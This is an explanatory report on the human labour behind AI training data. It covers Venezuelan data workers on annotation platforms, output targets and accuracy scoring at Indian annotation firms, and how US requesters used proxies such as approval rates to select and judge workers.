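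Workers who noticed a mistake in the instructions could have helped the requester by reporting it. Clickrating let them comment when they evaluated a search engine's results, and Miceli and Posada thought this made workers more engaged. Elsewhere, many workers kept quiet because they feared expulsion and had few ways to report a problem, Miceli and Posada explained in a summary for the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute.

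### Why workers stayed

Venezuela's economy collapsed after oil prices fell in 2014. *Deeply Embedded Wages* (Posada, 2024) cites a Venezuelan university's survey of more than 17,000 households, which put unemployment at 51% and poverty at 94.5% in 2021, when prices rose by 2,348%. Platforms paid in dollars or in digital currency tied to the dollar, so their workers' pay did not lose value with the bolivar. Rodrigo, a Clickrating worker, gave up a job as an IT consultant because he could earn dollars only online.

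The workers Miceli and Posada interviewed made between $15 and $60 a week. The researchers put the legal minimum wage in March 2021 at about one dollar a month, so an average week of data work paid as much as 20 months on the minimum wage. That comparison overstates how well the platforms paid. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, give a somewhat later figure of $138 a month for the average Venezuelan wage, about twice what their respondents earned from data work.

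Some workers could barely leave their platforms. Olivia, who worked for Tasksource, had diabetes and paid for her own insulin. The platform was her only source of income, and she was afraid to work outside her home during the pandemic because she thought Covid would kill her. Carolina, who worked for Clickrating, wanted to choose the best-paid tasks, but the platform limited what was available in Venezuela, so she took what she could get to reach the minimum payment. Miceli and Posada found that workers usually didn't turn down tasks they objected to on ethical grounds.

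The study concludes that poverty made workers obedient. The interviews support this, since several people said they did as they were told because they could not risk losing the money. But the study had no comparison group of better-off workers on the same platforms. Someone with savings might also give the requester's answer instead of their own because it is the answer that pays. Poverty did clearly affect whether workers who disliked these terms could afford to stop.

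### Workers' own guides

Workers themselves filled some of the gaps in the instructions. In groups on Facebook, WhatsApp and Discord, they told one another which tasks paid well and which requesters were unreliable. Yolima's groups warned members to avoid tasks with bugs, which could mark a correct answer as wrong. Estefanía disliked pornographic content but accepted tasks involving it when friends in her groups sent her a link and assured her the work was good.

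Some members wrote guides in Spanish that translated the labels and definitions, added more examples, and gave advice on keeping a high score. The member who wrote a guide to a Workerhub task called "No Hatred" stressed that it was based on personal experience, explained that the task was open only to accounts that had already received at least one payment, and listed tips for avoiding a ban. For workers who couldn't read the English original, a guide like this served as the instructions, although the requester had neither written nor approved it. A mistranslated definition could spread through a whole group without anyone at the company knowing why the labels had changed.

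Casilli and colleagues found similar online groups through 283 questionnaires and 19 interviews with Venezuelan workers. The groups, one of which was founded by an 18-year-old, helped members find suitable tasks and understand what clients wanted. Tubaro and colleagues found that workers also researched clients on their own to meet the clients' expectations. *Uninvited protagonists*, a study of Venezuelan data workers' personal networks, describes these ties as helping workers cope with the work, adapt it and, to a lesser extent, resist the platforms. The guides fit this description, since they helped people get paid under the requester's rules without changing those rules.

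### Joint instructions at Alamo

Alamo's most important client, the e-commerce company behind the identity-document project, wrote its instructions with Alamo's project managers and team leaders. The two companies had worked together for years, and the client spent considerable time and money training Alamo's staff for each project. The managers who had helped write the instructions could then answer questions about them. Written threats were unnecessary because reviewers and managers assessed each person's work.

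Even in this arrangement, the confidentiality agreement restricted what managers could tell workers about the client's plans. Workers said they wanted to know more about requesters and their products so they could do the job better. They also had little influence on the labels, and their concerns rarely reached a client. Of the projects Miceli and Posada observed, workers helped create the categories only in the vehicle-classification job.

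By organising, Alamo's workers had won permanent positions with a fixed salary and benefits, and in 2019 they were negotiating for home working and a better health plan. But Natalia, a project manager, said that Alamo preferred not to hire applicants who seemed likely to find an opportunity elsewhere. This preference served the firm's social mission and also gave it a workforce that would find it hard to leave.

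Miceli and Posada found Alamo's staff more engaged with their tasks than workers on Tasksource and Workerhub. Better communication may partly explain this, but Alamo also paid regular wages and kept teams together, so the comparison cannot show how much shared instructions contributed.

### Posada's *Platform Extractivism*

Posada developed the Venezuelan research into a book, *Platform Extractivism*, published in October 2026. It draws on interviews with 38 data workers and analyses of web traffic and annotation instructions. The title refers to economies that remove raw materials for other people's profit. Posada argues that the platforms took advantage of economic instability and sought out vulnerable people for their cheap labour.

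*Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) begins with María and Rogelio, a couple who had returned to Venezuela from Colombia after losing their incomes in the pandemic. Their 13-year-old son opened an account on a platform called Hive and labelled cars, signs and roads on an old computer that the government had given to schoolchildren. He earned 18 cents. Soon the children were labelling road images, María supermarket products and Rogelio warehouse items. On their best day, in December 2020, the family made $20. Pay fell sharply in early 2021, and by that summer they could not earn the $5 a week that Hive required for a withdrawal.

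A company using those road images would probably not have known that children had labelled them. In University of California Press's *Q&A with Julián Posada* (2026), Posada says that neither the platforms nor their clients know who the workers are. Some of the people he interviewed shared one account with their family, while others had many accounts each. A platform might therefore miscount its workers. Scores and bans apply to accounts, so a daughter could lose access to work because of her father's mistakes, and an accuracy score might average the work of people with different skills. Requesters who want several independent opinions about an image may also be paying the same person for more than one of them.

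Posada told Democracy Now!, in *Platform Extractivism* (2026), that most workers did not know who they were working for or why, and that some earned as little as 50 cents an hour. "The algorithm here is the manager," he said. Casilli and colleagues found that many Venezuelan workers did understand how their tasks contributed to AI, though they may not have known whose AI it was.

The best evidence on how a platform set pay comes from the records of Remotasks, a subsidiary of the US company Scale AI. Between March 2020 and April 2021, Remotasks ran a programme for Venezuelans with training, a minimum hourly wage and bonuses. Posada, Quijano and Tubaro analysed the hours, quality, bonuses and payments of all participants in *How do platforms pay data workers?*. The number of workers grew steadily in 2020, and many made the programme their main source of income. But the criteria for bonuses,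 sanctions and extra hours were unclear, and the platform capped the hours it would pay for. Participation fell in 2021 as conditions worsened, until Remotasks closed the programme.

The programme supports Posada's claim that platforms specifically sought out Venezuelans. It also shows why many were glad to have the work. María and Rogelio told Posada they were grateful for what the platforms had once given them, although they could no longer live on it. In the publisher's interview, Posada says that platforms were attracted not only by the crisis but also by the infrastructure Venezuela had built during its oil boom and by close communities, which gave workers the support they did not get from the government or the platforms.

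### Beyond the Venezuelan crisis

The platforms would not help researchers find workers, so Miceli and Posada advertised in popular workers' groups on Facebook and Discord, then asked participants to introduce others. As a result, every platform worker they interviewed had some connection to these groups. The study can show how the guides worked but not how many people used them. People who labelled images alone might have had a much worse time because they had no colleagues to warn them of faulty tasks, while those who had no problems may have had no reason to join a group or answer the advertisement. Posada's 2024 paper and his book draw on the same project, so they don't provide an independent check. He acknowledges that recruiting this way limits how far the results apply to others.

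Social ties seem to have been unusually important in Venezuela. According to Equal Times' *Venezuelan microworkers in the shadows of production and the public sphere*, 41% of Venezuelan workers in one survey had heard about data work from someone they knew, compared with 18% across Latin America. In Brazil, Tubaro and colleagues found that just 22% of workers took part in online groups, most of them passively.

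The same researchers asked workers in Argentina and Venezuela in 2021 and 2022, and in Brazil in 2023, how much they depended on the income.

| | Venezuela | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 214 | 220 | 477 |
| Data work is main source of income | 75% | 31% | 34% |
| Earnings go on necessities | 68% | 20% | 34% |
| More than 20 data tasks a month | 51% | 19% | 11% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $70 | $83 | $112 |

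These figures come from people who answered a paid questionnaire on the platforms Microworkers or Clickworker. Nobody knows the size or make-up of the whole workforce, so the percentages may not hold for workers elsewhere, but the differences between countries are large. Most of the Argentine respondents had their main income from another source, and more than half used their platform earnings as savings, so a ban would have been an annoyance to them. Someone like Olivia could have had to go without insulin if she were banned.

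Other findings depend less on the crisis. In any country, scoring workers against the requester's answers rewards them for guessing those answers, and a definition that leaves out hard cases is unclear to well-paid workers too. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), based on interviews with industry experts, describes instructions that were incomplete or altered by the time they reached annotators. One participant said that annotators sometimes did not understand why they were labelling certain things or how this served the overall purpose.

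## Targets and accuracy rates in Indian annotation firms

Annotators at Indian firms have a fixed salary, a laptop from the employer and a team lead who can answer questions, all of which most platform workers in Venezuela lacked. They must also meet a target rate, which sets how many items they finish in an hour or a day, and an accuracy rate, which measures how many of their labels pass review. Wang and colleagues asked about both rates in interviews in 2020 and 2021. For *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) observed annotators for 160 hours at two Indian centres in 2022 and saw how managers used such figures from hour to hour.

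### How firms set targets and raised them

Annotators had no say in their daily targets. A team lead often set the target based on experience with earlier projects and the client's deadline. Some firms had three annotators, those with the best, average and worst records, work through a random sample of the new images, then averaged how many they finished in an hour or a day. Other firms gave the sample to a whole team and used the team's average.

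If the three test annotators finish 70, 50 and 30 images in a day, the target is their average, 50, and the slowest must produce two-thirds more than in the test. Wang and colleagues found that firms commonly raised the target as soon as most annotators could reach it.

The daily target for one annotator, whom the study calls P15, rose from 30 images to 40, then 50, and finally 65. Her official hours were nine to six, so even without a lunch break, the time available for each image fell from 18 minutes to about 8.3. Part of the increase in her target may have been reasonable, because new annotators start slowly. Another annotator spent two weeks working out the keyboard shortcuts in his firm's software, which made him much faster.

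When targets rise this way, an annotator who shares a shortcut helps colleagues meet the current target but also brings the next increase closer. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In "The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives" (1980), Martin Weitzman analysed how workers respond when good results today raise tomorrow's quota, which gives them a reason to hold back. The Indian interviews contain no clear case of annotators holding back, and the man who had found the shortcuts was proud of them. Still, a firm that wanted annotators to teach one another would do better to keep the target unchanged for a while.

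Most annotators spent eight to ten hours a day on tasks, and sometimes twelve. They counted only task time, so they were probably at work for longer. P15 said that pressure to deliver early stretched her nine-hour day to ten or eleven hours. All the annotators said that their firms did not pay for the extra time. Working eleven hours instead of nine for the same salary cut P15's hourly pay by 18%.

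Images that annotators had to correct each morning did not count toward that day's target, so an annotator with a target of 65 and six images to correct had 71 to get through. Those who regularly met the target received praise in meetings or emails, but no bonus. P15 said that nobody complained if an annotator fell short, but the annotator still had to finish the work.

Targets also took little account of difficulty. Drawing a box around each car in an image is fairly quick, while semantic segmentation requires the annotator to assign every part of the image to a category, such as road, tree or pavement. One annotator had the same target for both. Several said they preferred easy tasks, which were often the only ones they could finish on time.

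### Three checks and 98% accuracy

The quality analysts who checked every label also had targets. P15 put the analysts' target at 250 images a day, or about 2.2 minutes per image over nine hours. An analyst's four or five annotators would produce 260 to 325 images a day at 65 each, so each increase in the annotators' target also left analysts less time for each image.

After all three rounds of checking, from the analyst up to the project manager, accuracy was usually around 98%. This figure comes from interviews and describes the finished data, so it doesn't measure the annotators' own accuracy. If an annotator gets 90 labels right out of 100 and the analyst corrects eight of the ten mistakes, the client's data are 98% accurate. The annotator's own accuracy rate, the share of labels that reviewers left unchanged, is about 90%.

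Even 98% accuracy leaves many mistakes in street photographs, which can contain dozens of objects. At 20 labels per image, an annotator who finishes 65 images a day produces 1,300 labels, and 26 of them will still be wrong after three checks. Three of the annotators said their companies wanted no errors.

Some firms and requesters used scripts to find missing boxes or attributes, which left analysts more time for checks such as whether a box fitted tightly around an object. Scripts could not catch everything. For example, one annotation tool sometimes moved boxes out of place just before it crashed. Only an analyst who knew about the fault would look for it, and others might reasonably have blamed the annotator.

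Layered checking has continued since these interviews. For *StarFlow* (2025), a project on turning sketches into structured workflows, a data-labelling company supplied 24 annotators in India, and each annotation went through at least three review stages. The project's researchers worked closely with the annotators and gave them extensive feedback, which was unusual among the requesters whom Wang and colleagues interviewed. The *StarFlow* researchers also say that the annotators earned more than fair market wages, but this is the requester's own account.

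### The dry-grass rejection

P23, an annotator, had a degree in mechanical engineering and more than two years' experience. His client rejected his team's labeling of roadside grass under a rule that wasn't in the guideline. He said the team could tell dry grass from gravel in summer images, but it had to label images from every season.

If 200 images in a rejected batch include a grassy verge and each takes three minutes to correct, the annotators have ten hours of extra work. Assuming the firm treated the client's rejection like any other correction, none of those hours would have counted toward the daily target.

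P23 may have been right that the distinction did not matter beyond a fence, but the client could have had a good reason for the rule. A car that must pull off the road in an emergency may need to distinguish a firm gravel verge from soft ground. The client could have explained this in a sentence, or learned from P23 that it didn't need the label in every image. Instead, his superiors dismissed his argument, although the firm had hired him partly for his technical knowledge.

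Wang and colleagues found that annotators missed their targets mainly because of unclear instructions, poor images and awkward software, none of which they fully controlled. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports that clear rules and higher pay improve annotators' performance, so clients have a commercial reason to write better guidelines. Only one annotator in the Indian interviews recalled a client adopting his suggestion. He had proposed a magnifying-glass icon that made small images easier to enlarge, which did not require the client to reconsider a label.

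### What requesters knew about the work

All twelve practitioners ranked data quality and cost as their top two priorities. They chose firms over platforms partly because firms would recruit and train annotators, check their work and manage the project, so the practitioners did not have to know how the labels were produced. One said that practitioners were "engineers hired to build ML rather than managing the crowd workers".

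Wang and colleagues describe production as a black box for requesters. A requester who received 10,000 labelled images on time could not tell whether the annotators had worked nine hours a day or eleven. If the firm met a tight deadline through unpaid overtime, the requester might reasonably assume the next batch could be ready just as quickly.

The technical lead in the United States who used hidden tests worked for the same company that told annotators how their labels had improved its model, so a company can do both. The study did not measure whether these annotators worked more accurately or stayed longer than others.

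Other practitioners accepted that knowing more about how annotators worked would improve the data over a long collaboration, but most still had no direct contact with annotators. Each requester would have to spend its engineers' time getting to know the annotators, while some of the benefit would go to the annotation firm's other clients, who would later use the same people.

### Engineering graduates in annotation jobs

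Job applicants also had trouble finding out what the work would involve. All 25 annotators had degrees in engineering or technology, which their firms had required. Many firms also tested applicants' programming, for example by asking for a short C program that distinguished odd numbers from even ones, but none of the annotators had ever needed to program at work. An interviewer asked one applicant which self-driving cars he liked.

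A manager in Kenya said a degree was a quick way to find people who could read the instructions, use a computer and understand what the labels were for. Firms therefore used it as a proxy for quality. The degree requirement and the programming test misled applicants into expecting a technical job. More than half of the annotators had seen annotation as a first step toward becoming an AI engineer. Only one had moved into data science, thanks to online courses in data analysis.

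Annotators typically became quality analysts after about six months, but only two of the 25 had risen above senior analyst. One woman was most frustrated that none of her employers gave annual raises, so her pay rose only when she was promoted. P15 said that firms preferred beginners because they were cheaper and hired experienced annotators mainly for short projects.

All eight experts who ran annotation companies said that annotators typically stayed for 12 to 18 months. This was partly because firms wanted to keep refreshing their workforce, which they thought would make it more diverse. Wang and colleagues point out, however, that recruiting by the same criteria brings in the same sort of people. At one expert's company, annotators employed directly in the United States had stayed for more than three years, while those hired through other firms kept changing. The high turnover may therefore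 have more to do with the terms of employment than with annotation itself.

About a third of the annotators had lost a job during the pandemic, and five were still looking for another. P15 had lost her first job after two months. She did not want to stay in the field, because firms hired many people for a project and dismissed them when it ended.

On October 26, 2026, Innodata, which supplies AI companies with labelled data and safety evaluations, reportedly dismissed nearly 550 people in India and others in the Philippines. Rout (2026), in *Mass Layoffs Hit Innodata*, reports that employees lost access to their devices during their shifts, before they received any formal notice. EconoTimes' *Innodata Shares Drop More Than 25% After India Job-Cut Reports* (2026) quotes a notice that cited a "ramp-down of the business assignment" but did not name the customer. Two days after the cuts, Innodata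 had not confirmed the number. Its two largest customers had provided about 71% of its revenue in the quarter to June, so a decision by either could affect hundreds of jobs. According to Business Today's *They logged in for a normal Monday* (2026), the email to employees said that the decision did not reflect individual performance, which implies that a high accuracy rate would not have protected anyone.

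### Hourly counts at two centres

Wang and colleagues interviewed people by video, and the pandemic prevented them from watching anyone work. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues were able to watch annotators at work. Between June and August 2022, the lead researcher made four week-long visits to two centres affiliated with a company the study calls Data Futures. She sat beside annotators, attended training and meetings, and talked with 30 annotators, eight team leads and seven managers. She also held nine longer interviews with senior staff. The centres, code-named Veera and Chandra, were in smaller cities and towns, and most annotators were local graduates in their twenties.

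At Chandra, nearly 100 annotators supported shops without tills, mostly in richer countries. Cameras and weight sensors tracked what each shopper picked up, and software charged the shopper automatically. When the software could not produce a reliable bill, an annotator in India watched the video and checked the shopping cart within minutes. The client paid for a fixed number of annotators and decided each week how many should work each shift. It wanted the most annotators at night, when North American shops were busy, and more on weekends with big football matches. Annotators had six days off a month, not necessarily consecutive or on weekends.

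In most other projects, annotators entered the number of tasks they had finished each hour in a shared spreadsheet. One team lead told annotators that they had to complete at least 25 an hour and could leave for lunch only if they had. At Veera, annotators checked whether pairs of products from online shops were the same, with a target of 250 pairs a day. Das, a junior team lead, said that someone who had matched only 30 or 40 by the end of the morning would probably rush in the afternoon and make more mistakes.

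The spreadsheet could also help annotators. If everyone's count fell at once, the lead knew the software was slow, and a single low count might mean somebody had a question. But clients did not see these details. Each evening a manager sent them a report with the number of tasks received, finished and pending, the number of annotators and their hours. When the software broke down for three hours one day, the report mentioned it in a single line beneath the figures.

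### Average handling time

Hourly targets made little sense for the shops, because an annotator might receive six carts in one hour and 20 in the next. Chandra used average handling time instead:

average handling time = total time spent on tasks of one type / number of those tasks finished

The centre agreed a baseline with the client for each type of task. Every day, an internal team calculated the average time for each type and for each annotator, and marked it green if it was at or below the baseline and red if it was above. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues reproduce a week of results from July 2022, but altered the task types and times to protect the client's confidentiality.

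| Type of task | Agreed minutes | Lowest and highest daily averages | Days over the agreed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction labelling | 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.1 | 0 of 7 |
| Person matching | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.3 | 1 of 7 |
| Check billing | 4.9 | 5.6 to 7.2 | 7 of 7 |
| Confirm shopper | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 1 of 7 |

Bill checks took longer than the agreed baseline every day that week, averaging about 6.4 minutes, or 30% over it. Because of the alterations, these figures cannot show how quickly annotators at Chandra worked, but they do show how such a problem would have appeared to managers. If an entire team misses a baseline seven days in a row, the baseline is probably too low, but the report would mark the figures red just as it would if the annotators had been slow.

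An annotator's average time also depends on which carts they receive. An annotator who checks nine simple carts in four minutes each and then spends 20 minutes on a complicated one averages 5.6 minutes, compared with a comfortable 4.0 without the last cart. Someone who happened to receive carts from several large families could look slow for the entire day.

### Error logs and the goodwill score

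Whenever a reviewer changed an annotator's answer, the centre logged the original as the annotator's error, and managers used these logs to calculate accuracy rates. Such logs are useful for finding people who need more training, but they are accurate only if reviewers are always right. If an annotator decides that "navy" and "dark blue" shirts are the same product and a reviewer disagrees, the annotator gets an error even if both names refer to the same shirt.

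Managers combined the figures into a performance score from 1 to 4. The score had three parts: productivity, accuracy and "goodwill". Goodwill covered whether the annotator complied with requests, took on tasks without being asked, supported teammates and was flexible. Managers also considered whether the annotator often asked for time off or took unplanned leave.

A centre that must supply a fixed number of people for every shift needs reliable attendance. But unplanned leave includes sick days, so an annotator with a chronic illness could receive a lower goodwill score than an equally accurate colleague. "Flexible" could mean helping with a new project or accepting a difficult shift without complaint. The score is therefore a doubtful measure of good annotation, since it partly measures how readily someone accepts the employer's terms.

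Chandhiramowuli and colleagues attribute the score to a "regime of counting", in which managers and clients assume that numbers can capture everything that matters about the work. They argue that this gives clients control over people they never meet, because clients have the most influence over what the centre counts. The goodwill score complicates their argument because it was the part of the evaluation that relied most on a manager's judgement, and so the part most open to favouritism. An annotator who gets on badly with the team lead might prefer a simple count of finished tasks.

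### Negotiating the numbers

Before starting a new type of task, the centres ran an exercise they called benchmarking. Annotators worked on the new data for about an hour, and a manager averaged the results and proposed a target to the client. Production began only after the client agreed. The annotators were usually the first to examine the data closely, so they had the best idea of how difficult the tasks were.

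Clients often asked for more anyway. In a mapping project at Veera, the test suggested a target of 50 tasks an hour, but the client expected 60 to 70. Raghu, the senior team lead, said the client had tried some samples itself. An annotator has 72 seconds for each task at 50 an hour, and about 51 seconds at 70. If the client pays for a fixed number of people, as the shop client did, raising the target from 50 to 70 would give it 40% more labels for the same fee.

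Clients may sometimes be right that a team can work faster, since better software could well make checking quicker. Shankar, an assistant manager on the shop project, described clients saying that a team that had done 100 tasks an hour might now do more, because the tasks had changed and the previous labels had already trained the software. But the annotators didn't know how much the software had improved, and the client didn't know how long the new tasks took. A trial on the new data could settle such a disagreement, unless the client treated the result as a starting point for negotiation.

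Centres also had a reason not to argue too hard over targets, because a dispute could damage a request for a bigger team. While team leads tried to keep targets down, senior managers were asking the same clients for more work. Veera, for example, began working for a large e-commerce client in 2012 with a team of five, and ten years later it had more than 1,500 annotators on that client's projects.

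Chandra went further to win work. The shop client's contract did not include quality analysts, but the centre checked every task at its own expense. It reported 99.5% accuracy and used the results to propose that the client pay for dedicated analysts. Balaji, a manager, said the client was "not that focussed on quality" at the time and had not yet replied to the proposal. The practitioners in the earlier interviews had all named quality as a priority. A client can want accurate labels and still leave the supplier to pay for checking them, especially when the supplier already checks them for free.

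Chandhiramowuli and colleagues conclude that clients used benchmarking to impose targets. Clients had the final say, but managers also described calls in which both sides tried to reach an agreement. The study does not report the target that the mapping client eventually accepted. The researchers interviewed no clients, who might have described the calls differently.

### Fatigue, help from colleagues and skipped tasks

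An hour-long test cannot measure how tired annotators get when they repeat the same task all day, possibly for weeks. If a team manages 50 tasks in the first hour and two fewer in each hour after that, it will complete 344 in eight hours, but a target of 50 an hour requires 400. Kantha, a senior manager at headquarters, said that clients did not acknowledge this. One solution would be to run the test over several ordinary days, but the client would wait longer for its data.

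The centres also credited each task to one person, although annotators often worked together. They turned their screens toward a neighbour to ask whether a shopper was picking up an apple or putting it back. In one video, an adult entered a shop with three children, who ran between the aisles choosing products, many of which the adult put back. Three or four annotators worked on the bill together, each following one child. If four people spend six minutes each on such a task, the centre uses 24 minutes of their time and records one finished task. The goodwill score gave some credit for supporting teammates, but the other three would not be credited with a task.

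Accuracy rates also encouraged people to avoid difficult tasks. Teju, an annotator at Veera, couldn't tell whether a product was a film or a video game. She asked her colleagues, who weren't sure either. One of them, Ram, advised her to skip it: "If our accuracy drops, they will call for a meeting and lecture us!"

Skipping hard tasks can raise an annotator's accuracy rate. If an annotator gets 99% of 90 easy tasks and 60% of 10 hard tasks right, their accuracy rate is about 95%. Skipping the hard tasks raises it to 99%, but the client then gets no answers to the questions its software handled worst.

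Chandhiramowuli and colleagues consider this a lost opportunity, because ambiguous cases could make the software more robust. Whether the opportunity is lost depends on what the client does with the skipped tasks. If it passes them to someone with better information, skipping is more helpful than guessing. If it drops them, the software will learn mostly from pairs of products that were easy to compare.

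### Weighing the two studies

The three researchers who wrote the 2022 study all worked at Google Research, and Google needs large amounts of labelled data. An annotator who hoped for a technical career might have been careful about what to tell Google researchers. The affiliation does not seem to have softened the study, which criticises unpaid overtime and says that the arrangements serve firms and requesters better than workers. Ding Wang, one of the three, also helped write *Making Data Work Count*, so the two studies are not fully independent, although they used different methods and visited or interviewed different people.

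Their samples are also narrow. A recruitment agency found Wang and colleagues' 25 annotators, who spoke English and mostly labelled images for self-driving vehicles. Wang and colleagues checked whether the agency had sought out graduates and concluded that a degree was a normal requirement in the industry. They warn that annotators who label medical images or work at impact-sourcing firms might have different experiences. The two centres that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues visited did practise impact sourcing, but both belonged to the same company's network, and its managers helped choose the projects.

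Career prospects looked better at these centres. Many team leads and managers had started as annotators, and the senior staff who gave long interviews had all been there for at least five years. Veera's growth had created positions to move into. But with one lead for every eight to ten people, most annotators would never become one. The researcher also did not hear from those who had left about why they did.

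Formal employment also brought benefits. The annotators interviewed by Wang and colleagues generally had leave, insurance and equipment, and most felt positive about their work and proud of their part in AI. A salaried annotator who made a mistake had to correct the label the next morning and perhaps go home late, whereas a platform worker could have lost the payment. Neither study reports salaries, so they don't show how well the pay made up for the extra hours.

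## How 52 requesters chose workers and judged their work

Requesters on a platform have to recruit workers and check their work themselves, often knowing them only by an ID, whereas clients of an annotation firm can leave both tasks to the firm's managers. To study how requesters do this, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues interviewed 52 of them in the United States between November 2022 and January 2023 for *The Problems with Proxies* (2024). Thirty-eight commissioned data work for research, for example in university labs, and 14 for commercial products. Forty-six had used Mechanical Turk. Thirty wanted text or images labelled, 19 wanted people to try out a system such as a chatbot, and 12 were collecting new data such as speech samples.

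Students on a graduate course in qualitative methods did most of the interviewing. After several months of training, they had to find a requester, often through their own contacts or an online forum, and interview that person for about 45 minutes from a script the researchers had written. The class produced 87 interviews. The researchers dropped 35 because the project did not fit the study or the interview was poor, but they did not explain how they judged interview quality. With about 50 interviewers, some will have pressed harder than others, and the answers about time and pay cover only some of the 52 remaining requesters.

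Recruiting through students' contacts may also be why nearly three-quarters of the requesters were researchers. The interviews are good evidence of what requesters did and the reasons they gave, but not of how common each practice was. Rothschild and colleagues do not present the group as representative.

### How requesters learned to post tasks and set pay

Most of the requesters had learned the job informally. Seventeen had help from colleagues or collaborators, 15 read the platform's documentation, and another 15 found articles, blog posts or shared code online. Nine watched YouTube tutorials, eight learned from an academic adviser and seven explored the site. Only three had support from the company that ran the platform.

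To estimate how long a task would take, 12 requesters guessed roughly, nine timed other members of their lab, and only three ran a formal pilot with workers. Eleven set pay by multiplying the estimated time by their local minimum wage, often $12 an hour. Another 11 chose an amount that felt right, such as 50 cents, or picked a number at random, and three divided their budget by the number of tasks.

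When requesters set pay by estimated time, an error in the estimate changes the hourly wage. A requester who thinks a task takes two minutes and wants to pay $12 an hour will offer 40 cents. If the task really takes five minutes, the worker earns $4.80 an hour, and the requester may still believe the job pays the minimum wage.

### Whom requesters pictured

Few requesters could say who did their tasks. Many assumed that the workers were "the general public". One admitted having "no idea", and another called them "strangers on the platform". A requester who corresponded with several workers who received disability benefits tended to picture the rest the same way, but recognised that these were just the people who wrote the most.

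Many requesters worried about "bad actors" who would submit anything to get paid. Academic requesters in particular expected workers to have some interest in the research. One acknowledged that people used Mechanical Turk for the money, but was frustrated by those who rushed through a survey or clicked at random. The interviews do not show how often workers cheated, but the fear of cheating explains many of the requesters' checks.

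Rothschild and colleagues noticed that requesters blamed bad data on bad workers, but when the data were good, they praised the data and did not ask who had produced them. According to the study, no requester described an individual worker as good, although one kept a worker on because "this person has been producing consistently good annotations".

### The proxies and what they stand for

Requesters used quality proxies both to decide who could start a task and to judge what came back.

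| Proxy | Hidden quality it stands for |
|---|---|
| **Before the task** | |
| Language setting or country | Understanding of English |
| Stated age | Being a legal adult |
| Location or time zone | Knowledge of a place, its news or its dialect |
| Approval rate | Care and skill |
| Number of past tasks | Experience |
| **After the task** | |
| Keystrokes and pasted text | Being human and writing one's own answers |
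| Time spent | Effort |
| Pattern of answers | Reading each question |
| Attention checks | Reading the instructions |
| Match with the majority | Correctness |
| Match with gold questions | Correctness |
| Requester's gut feeling | Overall quality |

Most requesters combined several of these methods. Filters used before a task deal mainly with hidden type, such as a worker's understanding of English, while keystroke and timing data deal mainly with hidden action, such as whether the worker read the question.

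### Language, age and location

Requesters who needed good English often screened workers by native language or country instead. One used a platform filter to admit only native speakers. Another admitted workers from countries where English is the main language, but had found no way on Mechanical Turk to make sure they were fluent. Rothschild and colleagues ask why an immigrant to an English-speaking country would not be fluent enough. Both filters would reject a Swede who has read English every day for 20 years and admit a native speaker who reads poorly. They also exclude varieties of English that a language model might need to understand.

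Requesters needed age checks because many projects could legally accept only adults. Academic requesters usually asked workers to confirm that they were at least 18, while commercial ones more often relied on the platform's own checks. A teenager can falsely claim to be 18, and checking the account holder's age does not show who is doing the work. The Venezuelan family Posada described included a 13-year-old who had opened his own account.

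Some requesters chose workers by location when a task needed local knowledge. One limited a task about American news and events to US residents. Another wanted people to label text in British, Irish, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand English, and filtered for those countries, knowing that workers elsewhere could use a virtual private network to appear to be in one of them. The filter also excluded people who spoke the right dialect but lived abroad.

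A third requester posted tasks during working hours in the countries where the intended workers lived. Nine to five in London in winter is 2:30 to 10:30 p.m. in India, when many people are awake and online. A London office worker who did data tasks after dinner would have missed the requester's tasks. This requester also read the longer answers for signs of a worker's "ethnic background" and judged whether it matched the target region. But people of many ethnic backgrounds live in Britain and Australia, so the requester could have doubted workers who lived where they claimed to.

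### Approval rates and task counts

On Mechanical Turk, a new requester could see little of a worker's history beyond their approval rate and number of past tasks. Requesters disagreed about how high these should be. One considered an approval rate above 95% good, another required at least 98%, and a third required 99%. One requester set the minimum number of past tasks at 50, another at 100 and a third at 1,000.

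The requester who asked for a 98% approval rate also required at least 50 past tasks. Under those rules, a newcomer with 50 tasks and one rejection (98%) qualifies, but someone with 5,000 tasks and 150 rejections (97%) does not, despite having a record a hundred times as long. A short record can also count against newcomers. At a minimum of 99%, a single rejection in the first 50 tasks excludes a worker, whereas someone with 1,000 tasks can have ten and still qualify.

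A worker's approval rate also depends on which requesters reviewed the work. One requester in the study accepted nearly everything and rejected work only when a person seemed to be deliberately spoiling the data. Others rejected submissions that disagreed with the majority or came back too quickly. A careless worker who mostly chose lenient requesters could therefore have a higher rate than a careful one who worked for strict requesters. The rate also doesn't distinguish between kinds of work. Having a thousand receipt transcriptions approved is very weak evidence that someone can recognise an insult in Irish English.

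Requesters who wanted workers from the general public undermined that aim with these filters. The requester who required 99% approval said the task should be open to ordinary people and avoid biases such as English fluency, but the filter admitted only people whose work earlier requesters had almost never rejected.

### Paying more for "Master" workers

Amazon offered a ready-made proxy, the Master qualification, which it gave to workers who had completed thousands of tasks to a high standard. It did not explain exactly how it chose them, and it charged requesters extra to hire only from this group.

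One requester said that a cost analysis had favoured paying "significantly more" for Masters because their results were so much better. Suppose ordinary labels cost 10 cents each and the requester throws away 40% of them. Each usable label then costs about 16.7 cents. If Masters' labels cost 14 cents each and the requester throws away only 5%, each usable label costs about 14.7 cents. In this example, Masters cost less per usable label, even without counting the time spent sorting good labels from bad.

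The study does not give the requester's figures, and the requester decided what counted as a good result. Clearer instructions might also have improved the ordinary workers' labels. Still, this requester was willing to pay more for good work and had checked whether it was worth it, while many of the others had set their prices without checking.

Other requesters were less impressed with Masters. One gave up on them after reading on a forum that requesters could find the same kind of worker using approval rates and other filters. The requester collecting English dialects thought Masters were an elite and wanted a broader group. A third considered the label unfair because workers did not know how to earn it.

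### Keystrokes, answer patterns and attention checks

Once work came in, some requesters examined how the worker had produced it. One wrote a tool to detect pasted text, and another recorded keystrokes and took rapid, repeated clicks as a sign of a bot (software posing as a worker). But an honest worker with an unreliable connection may write a long answer in another program and paste it in to avoid losing it. Fast clicking may come from practice, or from a task that consists of clicking.

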